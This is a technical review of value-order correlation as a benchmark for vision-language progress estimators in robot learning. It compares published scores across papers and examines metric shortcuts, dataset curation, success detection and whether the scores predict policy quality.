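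The anchor also gives a clue to the order, because in many demonstrations the scene looks less and less like the first frame as the robot moves objects around. An estimator could therefore score well by reporting how different each image is from the first frame, even if the changes don't advance the task. Ma and colleagues acknowledge a similar shortcut when the goal is an image, since a model can produce rising values by measuring only similarity to the final frame. In this setting, LIV, which compares images with the goal, scored only slightly below GVL. They didn't test similarity to the first frame separately.

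Shuffling also removes information that a good estimator may need. Suppose a robot has to put a cup in a cupboard and close the door. The closed cupboard looks the same at the start and at the end, and only the order of events shows that the cup is inside. With shuffled frames, a model may reasonably give the final scene 0%, because the prompt assigns 0% to an identical image. If it makes this mistake on the last three of 30 frames and orders all the others correctly, its rho is only 0.48. An estimator that receives the frames in order could avoid the mistake. A low score on shuffled frames can therefore be due to missing information as well as poor judgement.

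### Which frames should the sample include?

How hard it is to order shuffled frames also depends on which moments they show. *Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of choosing frames to test whether estimators can handle both large and small steps in time.

Sparse sampling uses only the main keyframes, the moments that separate one stage of a task from the next. In a video of shirt folding, these might show the crumpled shirt, the flat shirt and the shirt after each fold. The images differ clearly, so the test mainly measures whether the estimator can put the stages in order.

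Medium sampling adds evenly spaced frames between the keyframes, so the estimator also has to detect progress within each stage, such as a sleeve that is halfway across the shirt. If every stage gets the same number of frames, as in the authors' training data, a five-second fold counts as much as a minute of flattening.

Dense sampling spreads the frames evenly over the whole recording, as GVL does. Slow stages supply most of the frames, many neighbouring frames look nearly the same, and pauses appear in proportion to their length.

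The table gives average VOC over seven datasets. The VLAC model estimates the change in progress between two images. GRM is the authors' own model, here in its larger version with several camera views.

| Sampling | GVL | VLAC | GRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.96 |
| Medium | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.96 |
| Dense | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.94 |

As sampling becomes denser, GVL's average falls but VLAC's rises, although Tan and colleagues write that the older models tend to get worse. GRM hardly changes, but it has an advantage that denser sampling doesn't remove. Its input includes images of the initial scene and the goal, so each frame can be compared with both.

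Dense sampling is also less demanding than it appears, because swapping neighbouring frames barely lowers rho in a large sample. An estimator could swap every frame with a neighbour in a sample of 30, making 15 swaps, and still score 0.99. In a sample of six keyframes, a single such swap lowers rho to 0.94.

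## What scores have models reached, and can they be compared?

Published VOC averages on expert videos now exceed 0.9, whereas one of the first tests, in 2024, produced a median of 0.12. The models have improved, but researchers have also changed the videos, the number of frames and how they present the frames to the model. A score in one paper therefore doesn't reliably predict how the same estimator would score in another paper's test.

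### Scores from 2024 to 2026

Ma and colleagues first compared GVL with LIV on 1,000 videos, 20 from each of the 50 datasets in Open X-Embodiment. They published histograms of the scores instead of medians. When the goal was a written instruction, LIV's scores looked random, while GVL's were mostly positive and concentrated towards 1. LIV came close to GVL only when the goal was an image.

Most of those videos show a single arm doing a short, simple task. Ma and colleagues then tested GVL on videos of 250 longer tasks on the two-armed ALOHA robot, such as removing three gears from a board or folding a dress into eighths, with two demonstrations of each task. GVL's median score over the 500 videos was 0.12, and more than 60% of its scores were positive, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. When the prompt included another demonstration of the same task as a worked example, the median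 rose to 0.37 and 90% of scores were positive.

Both medians are low. For normally distributed data, a rho of 0.12 corresponds to about 54% of frame pairs in the right order, and 0.37 to about 63%. A rho of 0.92 corresponds to about 88%.

In the 2025 OpenGVL test by Budzianowski and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a VOC of 0.92 on videos of a robot opening doors, but scored between 0.33 and 0.56 on the other three datasets. The table shows some of the 13 models they tested. The first figure in each cell is the average VOC without worked examples, and the second is the average with two.

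| Model | NYU Door | Berkeley MVP | CMU Stretch | NYU Franka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.92 / 0.97 | 0.56 / 0.68 | 0.33 / 0.44 | 0.41 / 0.41 |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 / 0.87 | 0.41 / 0.42 | 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.53 / 0.29 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B (open) | 0.64 / 0.65 | 0.43 / 0.34 | 0.16 / 0.09 | 0.10 / 0.14 |
| MiMo-VL-7B (open) | 0.53 / 0.60 | 0.44 / 0.47 | 0.23 / 0.18 | −0.05 / 0.14 |
| Gemma-3-27B (open) | 0.64 / 0.82 | 0.14 / 0.16 | 0.10 / 0.14 | 0.02 / 0.10 |
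| Gemma-3-4B (open) | 0.02 / 0.05 | −0.02 / −0.04 | −0.05 / 0.03 | −0.04 / −0.02 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B (open) | 0.00 / 0.01 | −0.01 / −0.02 | 0.00 / −0.02 | −0.02 / −0.01 |

The choice of dataset matters about as much as the choice of model. Gemma-3-27B does reasonably well on door videos but scores barely above chance on the NYU Franka videos. Doors are probably easy because the door's angle changes steadily and directly shows the robot's progress. Without worked examples, the best open model, GLM-4.1V-9B, averaged 0.33 across all four datasets, and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.55. Adding examples helped in most cases, but GPT-4o's score on NYU Franka fell from 0.53 to 0.29.

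Budzianowski and colleagues also kept two harder datasets private, so nobody could train on them. Both show the same electronic assembly job, which requires sub-millimetre precision. A person does it in one dataset and a pair of robot arms in the other. Without examples, the models scored at or below chance. With two examples, many scored only 0.1 to 0.3.

In 2026, Chen, Harrison and colleagues got much higher scores from small open models with TOPReward, which uses the probability of the answer "True" instead of a written percentage. They suspected that open models understand the videos reasonably well but are bad at producing numbers.

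They tested it on 20 videos from each of 33 datasets they selected from Open X-Embodiment, and on their own benchmark, ManiRewardBench, which has 497 successful recordings of 113 tasks on four kinds of robot. The table also includes Robometer, a model trained specifically to evaluate robot videos. All columns except the last are for the 33 datasets.

| Method | Model | VOC | Kendall's tau-b | Pearson | Mean absolute error | VOC on ManiRewardBench |
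|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GVL | Molmo2-8B | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| GVL | Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| GVL | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.22 | – |
| TOPReward | Molmo2-8B | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| TOPReward | Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.16 | 0.94 |
| TOPReward | Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.19 | 0.86 |
| TOPReward | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.32 | – |
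| Robometer | 4B | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.18 | 0.86 |

Both open model families did far better with TOPReward than with GVL, but Gemini did worse. Chen, Harrison and colleagues think this may be partly because Google's interface puts every question in a chat format. In their experiments with open models, a chat format could substantially lower TOPReward's performance.

An estimator can have a positive VOC and still predict progress less accurately than a constant guess of 50%. If true progress rises evenly from 0 to 1, that guess has a mean absolute error of 0.25. Four of the eight rows have a higher value in the error column, including TOPReward with Molmo2-8B, which gets the order partly right, with a VOC of 0.53.

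General models have also improved since then. Without any task-specific training, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 90 out of 100 on Liu and colleagues' measure of progress tracking, which combines VOC with other metrics.

### Two papers with opposite rankings

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained Robometer on more than a million recordings to predict progress in one recording and to tell which of two recordings is better. Both they and Chen, Harrison and colleagues compared Robometer with TOPReward.

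Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues call their measure VOC, but calculate it as the Pearson correlation between the predictions and time, without converting either to ranks. An estimator that orders every frame correctly can therefore score less than 1 if its values rise unevenly. Chen, Harrison and colleagues also report Pearson correlations, so the same measure is available for both papers.

| Estimator | Robometer paper, familiar data sources | Robometer paper, new scenes | TOPReward paper, 33 datasets | TOPReward paper, ManiRewardBench |
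|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| TOPReward (Qwen3-VL-8B) | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

Each paper finds that its own estimator is better. Robometer does well in all four tests, but TOPReward's correlation in one paper is less than half its correlation in the other, even though both papers used Qwen3-VL-8B. The videos were different, but those in the Robometer paper can't have been exceptionally hard, since a third estimator, RoboReward-8B, scored 0.88 on the new scenes. If Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues used a chat format, that could explain much of the gap. Robometer may have had a smaller disadvantage in the tests by Chen, Harrison and colleagues, who gave it 15 frames although it learned from clips of eight.

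Researchers who want a strong result have much more reason to tune their own method carefully than a competitor's. Even researchers acting in good faith can tune their own method better, because a method's inventors know best which settings it needs.

An estimator's name may not identify what was tested. GVL's score, for example, depends on the model it prompts. In the Robometer paper, GVL prompts GPT-5-mini and scores 0.16 and 0.21. In the TOPReward paper, its Pearson correlation is 0.67 when it prompts Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 0 when it prompts Molmo2-8B on the same videos.

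Huang and colleagues point out that the original Robo-Dopamine and the later 2.0 release are different models. Tan and colleagues reported averages of 0.94 to 0.96 in their own tests of the original, using the larger version with several cameras. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues got 0.79 and 0.80 for the 2.0 release, but they withheld the image of the goal, which Robo-Dopamine was designed to use. They did this to test all the estimators under the same conditions, which is reasonable, but it means that their scores are for a different task.

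### How the tests differ

| Test | What the estimator receives | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| GVL (2024) | 30 shuffled frames, with the first one identified | 20 from each of 50 datasets, and 2 of each of 250 two-armed tasks |
| OpenGVL (2025) | 15 shuffled frames, with no examples or two | 50 from each of four datasets |
| VLAC (2025) | Pairs of frames in time order, with no example or one | Eight datasets, two of them also used in training |
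| Robo-Dopamine (2025) | Pairs of frames, plus images of the start and the goal, from one or more cameras | Seven datasets |
| Robometer (2026) | Frames in time order, up to the moment in question | Successful recordings from familiar sources and from new scenes |
| TOPReward (2026) | Frames in time order, up to the moment in question | 20 from each of 33 selected datasets, and 497 recordings from ManiRewardBench |

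The order of the frames is probably the most important difference, because the length of TOPReward's input is a clue to elapsed time that GVL doesn't have. This also affects comparisons within the TOPReward paper, where Qwen3-VL-8B scores 0.22 with GVL and 0.87 with TOPReward. The two methods differ in their inputs as well as in how they extract an answer.

Chen, Harrison and colleagues checked whether TOPReward takes the instruction into account. On 150 successful recordings, the average log-probability of "True" for the complete video was −1.68 (a probability of roughly 19%) with the correct instruction and −5.04 (roughly 0.6%) with an instruction from another task. The final score therefore depends strongly on the instruction. But this test only covers the score at the end of the video, and the rise during the video could still be partly due to its growing length.

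Camera views also affect the score. GVL's main results for the two-armed tasks use only the camera above the table, and the robot's arms can hide small objects from it. With evenly spaced frames, the larger version of Tan and colleagues' model averaged 0.89 with one camera and 0.94 with several. On one dataset, AGIBOT-World, the additional views raised its score from 0.89 to 0.96. A gap of 0.05 between two papers could therefore come entirely from the cameras.

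The selection of videos is harder to correct for. Ma and colleagues used all 50 datasets in Open X-Embodiment, including some in which robots moved roughly at random, and GVL's averages for individual datasets ranged from −0.85 to at least 0.74. Chen, Harrison and colleagues used only 33 datasets, which they considered high-quality. This is the right choice for a test that assumes expert demonstrations, but it makes a high average easier to reach.

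Some estimators have also been trained on recordings from the datasets used to test them. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, introduced VLAC and listed its scores beside those that Ma and colleagues had published for GVL. Without worked examples, the larger VLAC model scored 0.97 on Bridge and 0.92 on DROID, both of which were among its training sources, while GVL scored 0.51 and −0.01. On RT-1 and Dobb-E, which VLAC had not trained on, it scored 0.71 and 0.47, slightly below GVL's 0.74 and 0.53.

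VLAC may well be better than GVL at judging familiar robots, but these figures show no advantage on unfamiliar ones, even though VLAC received its frames in order and GVL didn't.

### Estimators that output changes

VLAC differs from GVL in another way that affects its VOC. Its output for a pair of frames is a change in progress, *c*, which is negative if the second frame is further back. To calculate VOC, Zhai and colleagues have to build a progress curve from these changes. They start at 0 and apply the rule

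*v*_new = *v* + *c*(1 − *v*)

Here 1 − *v* is the work that remains, so *c* is the share of the remaining work that the robot does between the two frames. VLAC's training labels follow the same definition. In a demonstration with *T* frames, the label for comparing frame *i* with frame *i* + Δ*t* is Δ*t*/(*T* − *i*), the fraction of the remaining time that passes between them. The rule therefore gives back normalised time when the predictions are perfect.

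Now suppose that a broken critic ignores the images and outputs a random number between 0 and 1 for each pair. Three steps might look like this:

| Step | Output *c* | Remaining work, 1 − *v* | New value of *v* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.685 |

The curve rises at every step, so its VOC is 1. Reversing the order of the three outputs would give a curve of 0.50, 0.55 and 0.685, and VOC would again be 1. Each step multiplies the remaining work by 1 − *c*, which is less than 1 whenever *c* is positive, so the remaining work shrinks regardless of what the video shows.

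The critic doesn't have to be positive every time to get an excellent score. Suppose it ignores the images and randomly outputs a small step forward in 80% of comparisons and an equally small step back in the other 20%. Over 30 frames, the upward drift is much larger than the random variation around it, so VOC would typically still be above 0.9. An upward bias wouldn't help GVL, because adding ten points to every estimate leaves the order of the frames unchanged.

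VLAC doesn't always report progress. Its larger version gave negative outputs for 2% of comparisons on Bridge, where its VOC was 0.97, and for 32% on RH20T, an unfamiliar dataset where its VOC was 0.17. Zhai and colleagues also trained it on pairs in both directions and tested it on reversed videos, which would expose a critic that always reports progress. An evaluator could also show each pair in random order and change the sign of the output when the pair is reversed. A constant bias would then cancel out on average instead of accumulating.

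The rule also treats losses differently from gains. If a robot has done 90% of the work and then undoes all of it, *c* has to be −9 for the estimate to return to 0. An output of −1, the same size as the largest possible step forward, lowers the estimate only to 0.8. Robo-Dopamine multiplies negative changes by the work already done instead of the work remaining, so an output of −1 always returns the estimate to 0.

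Its accumulated curve would still rise if the critic's output were always positive. But Tan and colleagues average that curve with two other estimates, one comparing each frame with the start and the other comparing it with the goal. Errors in those comparisons don't accumulate from frame to frame.

### Can VOC rank two reward signals?

In *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning*, Barbeau, Roy and colleagues (2026) used VOC to decide which of two systems gives a robot better feedback. Their system, LAGO, predicts how an action will change a scene and what the scene should look like at several later points in the task. It then searches for actions that bring the scene close to those intermediate goals.

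Barbeau and colleagues wanted to know whether a separate progress estimator would guide this search better. Robo-Dopamine was too slow to try. It takes about 450 milliseconds to evaluate one image, compared with 11 for LAGO, and a planner must evaluate many imagined scenes before each action. They instead compared the two systems' VOC in a simulated scene with a drawer, a window and a cube. For the instruction "Lock the window", LAGO scored 0.97 and Robo-Dopamine 0.69. LAGO also had the higher average over all the goals in the scene. They conclude that LAGO provides the better reward signal.

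The comparison supports the narrower conclusion that LAGO's output follows the order of frames more closely in this simulator. LAGO learned its intermediate goals from 10,000 expert demonstrations, with labels that, like VLAC's, give the fraction of the remaining time that has passed. It was therefore trained on almost exactly what VOC measures.

Robo-Dopamine, by contrast, was not trained on these tasks. Tan and colleagues normally adapt it to a new task with one demonstration, and when they skipped this step in their own robot experiments, the success rate of the resulting policies fell from 85% to 63%. Barbeau and colleagues also criticize Robo-Dopamine because its output hardly changes in the middle of the window episode. The model may have failed to detect progress, but its output could also be correct if the arm is only travelling at that point.

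For faster estimators, the researchers measured the outcome they cared about, which was how often planning succeeded. In the same simulated scene, planning succeeded in 55% of trials with LAGO and in 49% with a version of LIV that they had trained on the expert demonstrations. They have no success rate for Robo-Dopamine, so its lower VOC doesn't establish that a robot would plan worse with it.

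## Does the score predict data quality, task success or better policies?

A low VOC can come from a weak estimator, a poor demonstration, a camera that misses the action or an unclear instruction. To find out which, a researcher has to change one of them and score the same recordings again.

Lv, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ViVa*, scored several estimators on the same 50 recordings of a robot packing an item into a cardboard box. GVL's rank correlation with time was −0.11 and TOPReward's was 0.50. A VLM that they had trained on about 20 hours of recordings of this and two other tasks scored 0.945. Someone who saw only GVL's score might have discarded the recordings as poor data.

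Changing the camera also changes the score. Ma and colleagues recorded their two-armed demonstrations with four cameras and scored each view separately. Without worked examples, GVL scored highest with the camera facing the table from the front. Every view showed the same demonstrations, so the differences in score came from the images.

Ma and colleagues used the same Open X-Embodiment videos first to test GVL and then to judge the data. They therefore treat a low score on a dataset as noise when testing GVL and as a sign of poor data when ranking datasets, so no score could count as evidence against GVL on that dataset. Even with a good average over 50 datasets, GVL might interpret a bare table well and a cluttered kitchen badly.

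### GVL's ranking of datasets

The table shows the six datasets that Ma and colleagues highlight, with scores for a second VLM, GPT-4o, from their appendix. A dash means the appendix has no GPT-4o score for that dataset.

| Dataset | How the robot was controlled | VOC with Gemini 1.5 Pro | VOC with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | By people | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Dobb-E | By people | 0.53 | – |
| Bridge | By people | 0.51 | 0.64 |
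| QT-Opt | Automatically | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| DROID | By people | −0.01 | – |
| RoboNet | Automatically, partly at random | −0.85 | 0.24 |

Ma and colleagues write that the ranking matches human intuition, and it does for RT-1, Bridge and QT-Opt with both models. RoboNet's score of −0.85 is much harder to explain. If a robot moves at random, its frames have no meaningful order, so the scores should average about 0. The estimator would have to put most videos in almost exactly reverse order to average −0.85.

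More likely, the model mostly didn't answer. In a note on their histograms, Ma and colleagues attribute a tall bar at −1 to refusals and to answers that didn't follow the required format. They don't publish how many such cases each dataset had, so the counts here are inferred. If the answered RoboNet videos averaged 0, about 17 of the 20 must have received −1 for a missing or unusable answer. Another dataset, from the German Aerospace Center, averages exactly −1 with both models, which is practically impossible unless every video received the penalty.

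A VLM may reasonably refuse when a robot waves its arm with no apparent goal. But refusal depends heavily on the VLM, as RoboNet's positive score with GPT-4o suggests. The score for the D3Field dataset similarly rises from −0.70 with Gemini to 0.54 with GPT-4o.

Averaging these penalties with real correlations can also give good data a lower score than random guessing would get. If a model scores 0.8 on half of a dataset's videos and refuses the other half, the average is −0.1. It would be better to publish the share of videos with a usable answer separately from the average VOC of those videos.

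### Was DROID bad data?

DROID contains 76,000 demonstrations collected by people at 13 institutions, so its score of −0.01 is surprising. Ma and colleagues looked at some of its low-scoring recordings and found that in many of them the camera angle was poor or the arm or objects were mostly hidden. They therefore attribute the low score to the cameras rather than the operators. They add that the low score agrees with earlier work, in which removing DROID from a large training mix improved the final policy.

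The work they cite, *OpenVLA* (2024), is more cautious. It describes training a general robot policy on many datasets, with DROID as 10% of the mix. The policy's accuracy in predicting DROID's actions stayed low throughout, so its developers removed DROID for the final third of training to avoid risking the policy's quality. They suggest that fitting such diverse data may take a larger model or a larger share of DROID in the mix, and they don't blame the demonstrations for the low accuracy.

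*Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators* (Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues, 2025) treats the same episode as evidence that DROID hurt performance, and mentions too little operator supervision as one hypothesis among many. Hidden objects, great diversity and loosely supervised operators could each explain why a policy struggled with DROID, and a VOC near zero doesn't distinguish between them.

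Later work showed that the DROID dataset as a whole was useful, despite its near-zero score. *FAST* (2025) introduced a more compact way of converting a robot's movements into the symbols that a model predicts, and used it to train a policy on DROID. Without further training, the policy followed written instructions in unfamiliar surroundings on three university campuses. Some DROID recordings may still be worthless, and filtering them out might have produced an even better policy.

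### Good video and good training data

Hejna and colleagues consider a quality score good if a policy trained only on the demonstrations above some threshold performs well. By this standard, a bad camera angle is a defect in a demonstration, because the policy has to learn from the images that camera recorded. If the operator could see a cup that the camera couldn't, the images will lack information that the operator used to choose the movements. VOC can therefore detect one kind of defect that matters for training, at least when the policy and the estimator use the same camera.

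VOC ignores the recorded actions and scores each video separately. Suppose one operator always folds the left sleeve first and another always folds the right one first. Every video could score 1, although the combined data contains two conflicting actions for the same situation. Hejna and colleagues' method accounts for such conflicts by giving a high score to demonstrations that contribute to a dataset in which actions vary widely overall but are predictable from the robot's current situation. Filtering with this score improved policies by 5–10% on RoboMimic, a standard set of robot tasks.

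*CUPID* (2025), another study of how to select demonstrations, reports that intuitive measures of quality can fail to match how policies learn, and that selecting data with them sometimes produced worse policies than selecting at random. We don't know whether GVL's dataset ranking would do better, because Ma and colleagues compared it with intuition rather than with policies trained on the ranked datasets.

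### Finding problems in shared datasets

Budzianowski and colleagues used OpenGVL to look for problems in robot recordings that volunteers had shared on Hugging Face, a site for models and data. The site had more than 13,000 such datasets, too many for people to watch.

In one dataset, a toy excavator has the instruction "Dig grass and dump in dump truck". The estimates often fell when they should have risen, probably because the instruction doesn't specify how much grass to move or what counts as a dump. In another, a robot has to take out a vial and put it into "another pocket", although there are several. A third dataset shows a robot moving chess pieces from a red circle to a blue one. Its scores may have been low because the model didn't seem to interpret the instruction correctly, or because the lighting often made the arm camera's images useless.

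The fourth case is different because the dataset's average VOC was high. Only episode 93 of its 150 recordings had a progress curve that clearly differed from the others, and it was a faulty example. Comparing recordings of the same task is a better use of the score than comparing datasets, because the robot, camera, instruction and estimator usually stay the same, so a single outlier probably reflects something that happened in that recording.

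These cases show that checking recordings with low or unusual scores can uncover real problems. They don't show how often, because Budzianowski and colleagues don't count the low-scoring recordings that were fine, of which there may be many. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the model that flagged episode 93, scored only 0.02 on the NYU Franka demonstrations in their benchmark, so automatically deleting low-scoring data would have removed nearly all of them. An unclear instruction is also a poor reason to delete a video, since a person can quickly rewrite the instruction.

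Budzianowski and colleagues call a high score a "necessary but not sufficient condition" for good data. It is certainly not sufficient. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, recorded a robot that had to lift a lid and put it on a table without touching a bowl. The robot knocked the lid into the bowl, but the progress estimates from all three models they tested kept rising. The attempt would therefore get a high VOC, even though a person would reject it.

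It is doubtful that good data must have a high score. DROID scored near zero, yet training on it still produced a capable policy. Ma and colleagues also concede that VOC may not suit tasks such as wiping and stirring, in which the frames have no unique order. A high score is necessary only if the estimator interprets the scene correctly and the task advances from frame to frame. Unless both are known to be true, a low score is a reason to watch the video but not to discard it.

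### Can VOC detect success?

Ma and colleagues also tried VOC as a success detector, discarding any attempt that scored below 0.5. They tested it on the simulated attempts at six two-armed tasks. About half of the attempts had succeeded. As a baseline, they gave the same VLM the whole video and asked whether the robot had succeeded.

In the table, precision is the share of reported successes that were real, and recall is the share of real successes that the detector found.

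| Detector | Accuracy | Precision, as published | Recall, as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC threshold, no worked example | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| VOC threshold, one worked example | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Direct question | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| Direct question with written reasoning | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.68 |

VOC was the more accurate detector, and guessing would have been right about half the time. But the precision and recall columns are probably swapped. If half of the attempts succeeded, a recall of 0.73 means the VLM, when asked directly, correctly identified about 37% of all attempts as successes. A precision of 0.33 would then mean it wrongly reported success for another 74% of attempts, although only 50% had failed. With the columns swapped, all four rows fit a success rate between 48% and 50%. The swap also fits the VLM's reported bias towards answering that the robot had failed.

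The correction matters for the next experiment, in which Ma and colleagues trained policies on the attempts that each detector accepted. Filtering by VOC helped at every threshold they tried, with a slight dip at 0.75, where too few attempts remained. Filtering by the direct question often produced a worse policy than training on all the attempts. They attribute this to failures in the training data. But with the columns swapped, the direct question accepted no larger a share of failures than VOC did and rejected two-thirds of the successes, so the policy may have suffered mainly from a lack of data.

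At an accuracy of 0.75, one attempt in four gets the wrong label. Many of these errors are inherent in the method, because VOC doesn't measure whether the task was finished. With the scores of failed attempts spread roughly evenly between −1 and 1, about a quarter of them would pass a threshold of 0.5.

Methods that estimate completion itself detect success better than VOC does. Chen, Harrison and colleagues tested several detectors on 150 successful and 129 failed attempts by real robots. They measured ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. GVL's VOC reached 0.73. TOPReward reached 0.94 with the same VLM, Qwen3-VL-8B, by combining the rise in the model's confidence during the video with a direct question about the whole video. Robometer reached 0.93. Part of the gap is due to GVL's weakness with this VLM, and VOC from a stronger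 estimator would probably have done better.

Deciding which of two attempts is better is harder than detecting success. Tian and colleagues used attempts from RoboArena, in which people at several institutions test robot policies and rate each attempt from 0 to 100. For every pair of attempts at the same task, they checked whether an estimator's ranking matched people's preference. They tested GVL with GPT-5, Robo-Dopamine and a model called ReWiND.

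On simple tasks such as picking up and placing an object, the estimators agreed with people on 72–77% of pairs. On tasks that required a tool, such as wiping a whiteboard, they agreed on only 52–62%, compared with 50% for guessing. Tian and colleagues added up the estimates over each video, so differences in speed and length may have caused some of the disagreement. They didn't calculate VOC for these attempts, but they argue that it misses the same problems the estimators missed, such as spilled nuts or an object left in an unstable position.

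### Do higher scores lead to better policies?

The GVL paper concludes that VOC has "strong predictive power" for policy learning. The evidence comes from seven tasks on a real two-armed robot. For each task, Ma and colleagues trained one policy by ordinary imitation and another in which each step of a demonstration had the weight

exp(*τ*(*vₖ*₊₁ − *vₖ*))

where *vₖ* is GVL's estimate before the step, *vₖ*₊₁ is the estimate after it, and *τ* sets how strongly the weights differ. They tested each policy ten times, and fractions are possible because some attempts earned partial credit.

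| Task | Average VOC | Ordinary imitation | Weighted with GVL | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over a banana | 0.73 | 5 | 7 | +2 |
| Fold a dress | 0.66 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Close a laptop | 0.59 | 6.5 | 9 | +2.5 |
| Put a bowl in a rack | 0.57 | 6 | 7 | +1 |
| Hand over a pen | 0.43 | 0 | 1.5 | +1.5 |
| Remove gears | 0.19 | 7 | 4.67 | −2.33 |
| Open a drawer | 0.09 | 6 | 4 | −2 |

Weighting helped on four tasks, made no difference on one and hurt on two. The overall success rate rose only from 54% to 57%. The two tasks that got worse also had the lowest VOC. Ma and colleagues explain that the overhead camera couldn't resolve the gears and the drawer well enough to show progress.

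The rank correlation between VOC and the change in success is 0.64. With only seven tasks, unrelated numbers would produce a correlation at least this high about 7% of the time. Without the two worst tasks, the correlation falls to 0.10. Each change in success is also uncertain, because two policies that both succeed half the time will often differ by two successes in ten trials.

These results do suggest a modest use for VOC. If an estimator scores close to zero on demonstrations of a task, one shouldn't use it to weight those demonstrations. But the results give little reason to prefer an estimator that scores 0.7 to one that scores 0.5.

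Even the highest scores may not help. An estimator that always outputs normalised time has a VOC of 1, but its estimate rises by the same amount at every step, so every step in a demonstration gets the same weight. Within that demonstration, the method is then equivalent to ordinary imitation. Weighting helps only when the estimate rises faster during useful steps than during wasted ones.

Lv and colleagues give a similar explanation for one of their results. They trained robots by reinforcement learning with either the VLM mentioned above or ViVa, an estimator they had adapted from a video generator, and kept the rest of the training the same.

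| Task | VLM's rank correlation | ViVa's rank correlation | Success with the VLM | Success with ViVa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a shirt | 0.72 | 0.98 | 70% | 90% |
| Pack a box | 0.945 | 0.85 | 60% | 70% |
| Tidy a paper roll | 0.94 | 0.95 | 60% | 80% |

On the box task, the estimator with the lower correlation produced the better policy. Lv and colleagues point out that a model whose estimates barely distinguish one action from another gives a robot nothing to learn from, however well those estimates follow time. All the success rates are multiples of 10%, so each task may have had only ten trials. If so, the two policies differed by a single trial on the box task. The other two tasks fit the idea that higher correlation helps, but on the paper task the correlations are almost equal and the success rates differ by 20 points.

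TOPReward has higher VOC than GVL in most tests with open models, and its policy results are also better. Chen, Harrison and colleagues used it to weight 50 demonstrations of each of six tasks for a small single-armed robot. The weighted policy did better than ordinary imitation on all six, earning 68% of the possible points against 48%. They report no VOC for the individual tasks, so readers can't check whether the gains were largest where VOC was highest. But in the experiment by Hu and colleagues described earlier, selecting data with a GVL-style prompt lowered a policy's success rate from 44% to 34%.

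### What happens when the correlation becomes the reward?

*Rank-Then-Act* (Maksyuta, Bredis and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to maximise the correlation itself. Most of its experiments used two Game Boy games: *Catrap*, a puzzle game in which a wrong move can lead to a dead end, and *Kirby*, a longer action game.

The first stage trains a VLM to order frames. It receives the first frame of a clip from an expert's video and the remaining frames in random order, and must rank them. Its reward is the Spearman correlation between these ranks and the true order, or −1 if a program can't read the answer. The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, generates several answers to the same question and makes the better ones more likely. On almost all videos, the correlation passed 0.9 within 300 training steps.

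In the second stage, the VLM stays fixed while an agent learns to play. After every 15 moves, the VLM ranks the agent's most recent frames twice, each time from a different random order. The agent's reward is the average correlation between these rankings and the true order. The agent gets no points from the game and no signal when it completes a level. The idea is that the VLM has learned from experts what progress looks like, so it can restore the order of the agent's frames only if the agent is making similar progress.

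The table shows the share of attempts in which the agent completed the level or, in *Kirby*, reached the first boss.

| Reward | *Catrap* level 2 | *Catrap* level 4 | *Catrap* level 6 | *Kirby* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-Then-Act | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| The same method without the first stage | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Rank2Reward, an earlier method based on frame order | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.13 | – |
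| A reward only for completing the level | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

These are good results for an agent that receives no signal of whether it has won. In the best run, the correlation between reward and success during training was 0.76 on level 2 and 0.87 on level 4, but only 0.42 on level 6 and 0.13 in *Kirby*. For the untrained VLM, the correlation was about 0 throughout.

The experiment provides better evidence than GVL's seven tasks that frame order can guide learning, but VOC is a weak test of the resulting system. The first stage trains the VLM to put frames from expert videos in order, so a high VOC on similar videos mainly confirms that the training worked. The second stage trains the agent to produce frames that the VLM can put in order, so a high VOC on the agent's own play is also unsurprising and doesn't show that the agent completes the level.

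Maksyuta and colleagues report several cases in which the VLM's scores did not match actual progress or success. In MetaWorld, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, the VLM occasionally gave high scores to attempts that looked plausible but failed. In one *Catrap* experiment, the reward rose steadily while success didn't, because each attempt was too short to finish the level. A VLM trained on a different level gave a score of 0.66 to a character that walked into a dead end. In *Kirby*, where the background also moves, another VLM gave only 0.15 to a character that was clearly advancing.

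They also spliced together forward and reversed pieces of expert videos, so that the scene moved back and forth without making progress. When they calculated the reward over one-second windows, it kept accumulating. Windows of three to five seconds mostly solved this, and longer ones gave rewards near zero. Short windows may fail because the first frame of each window serves as the anchor, and a model that sorts frames by their difference from the anchor would reward movement in either direction.

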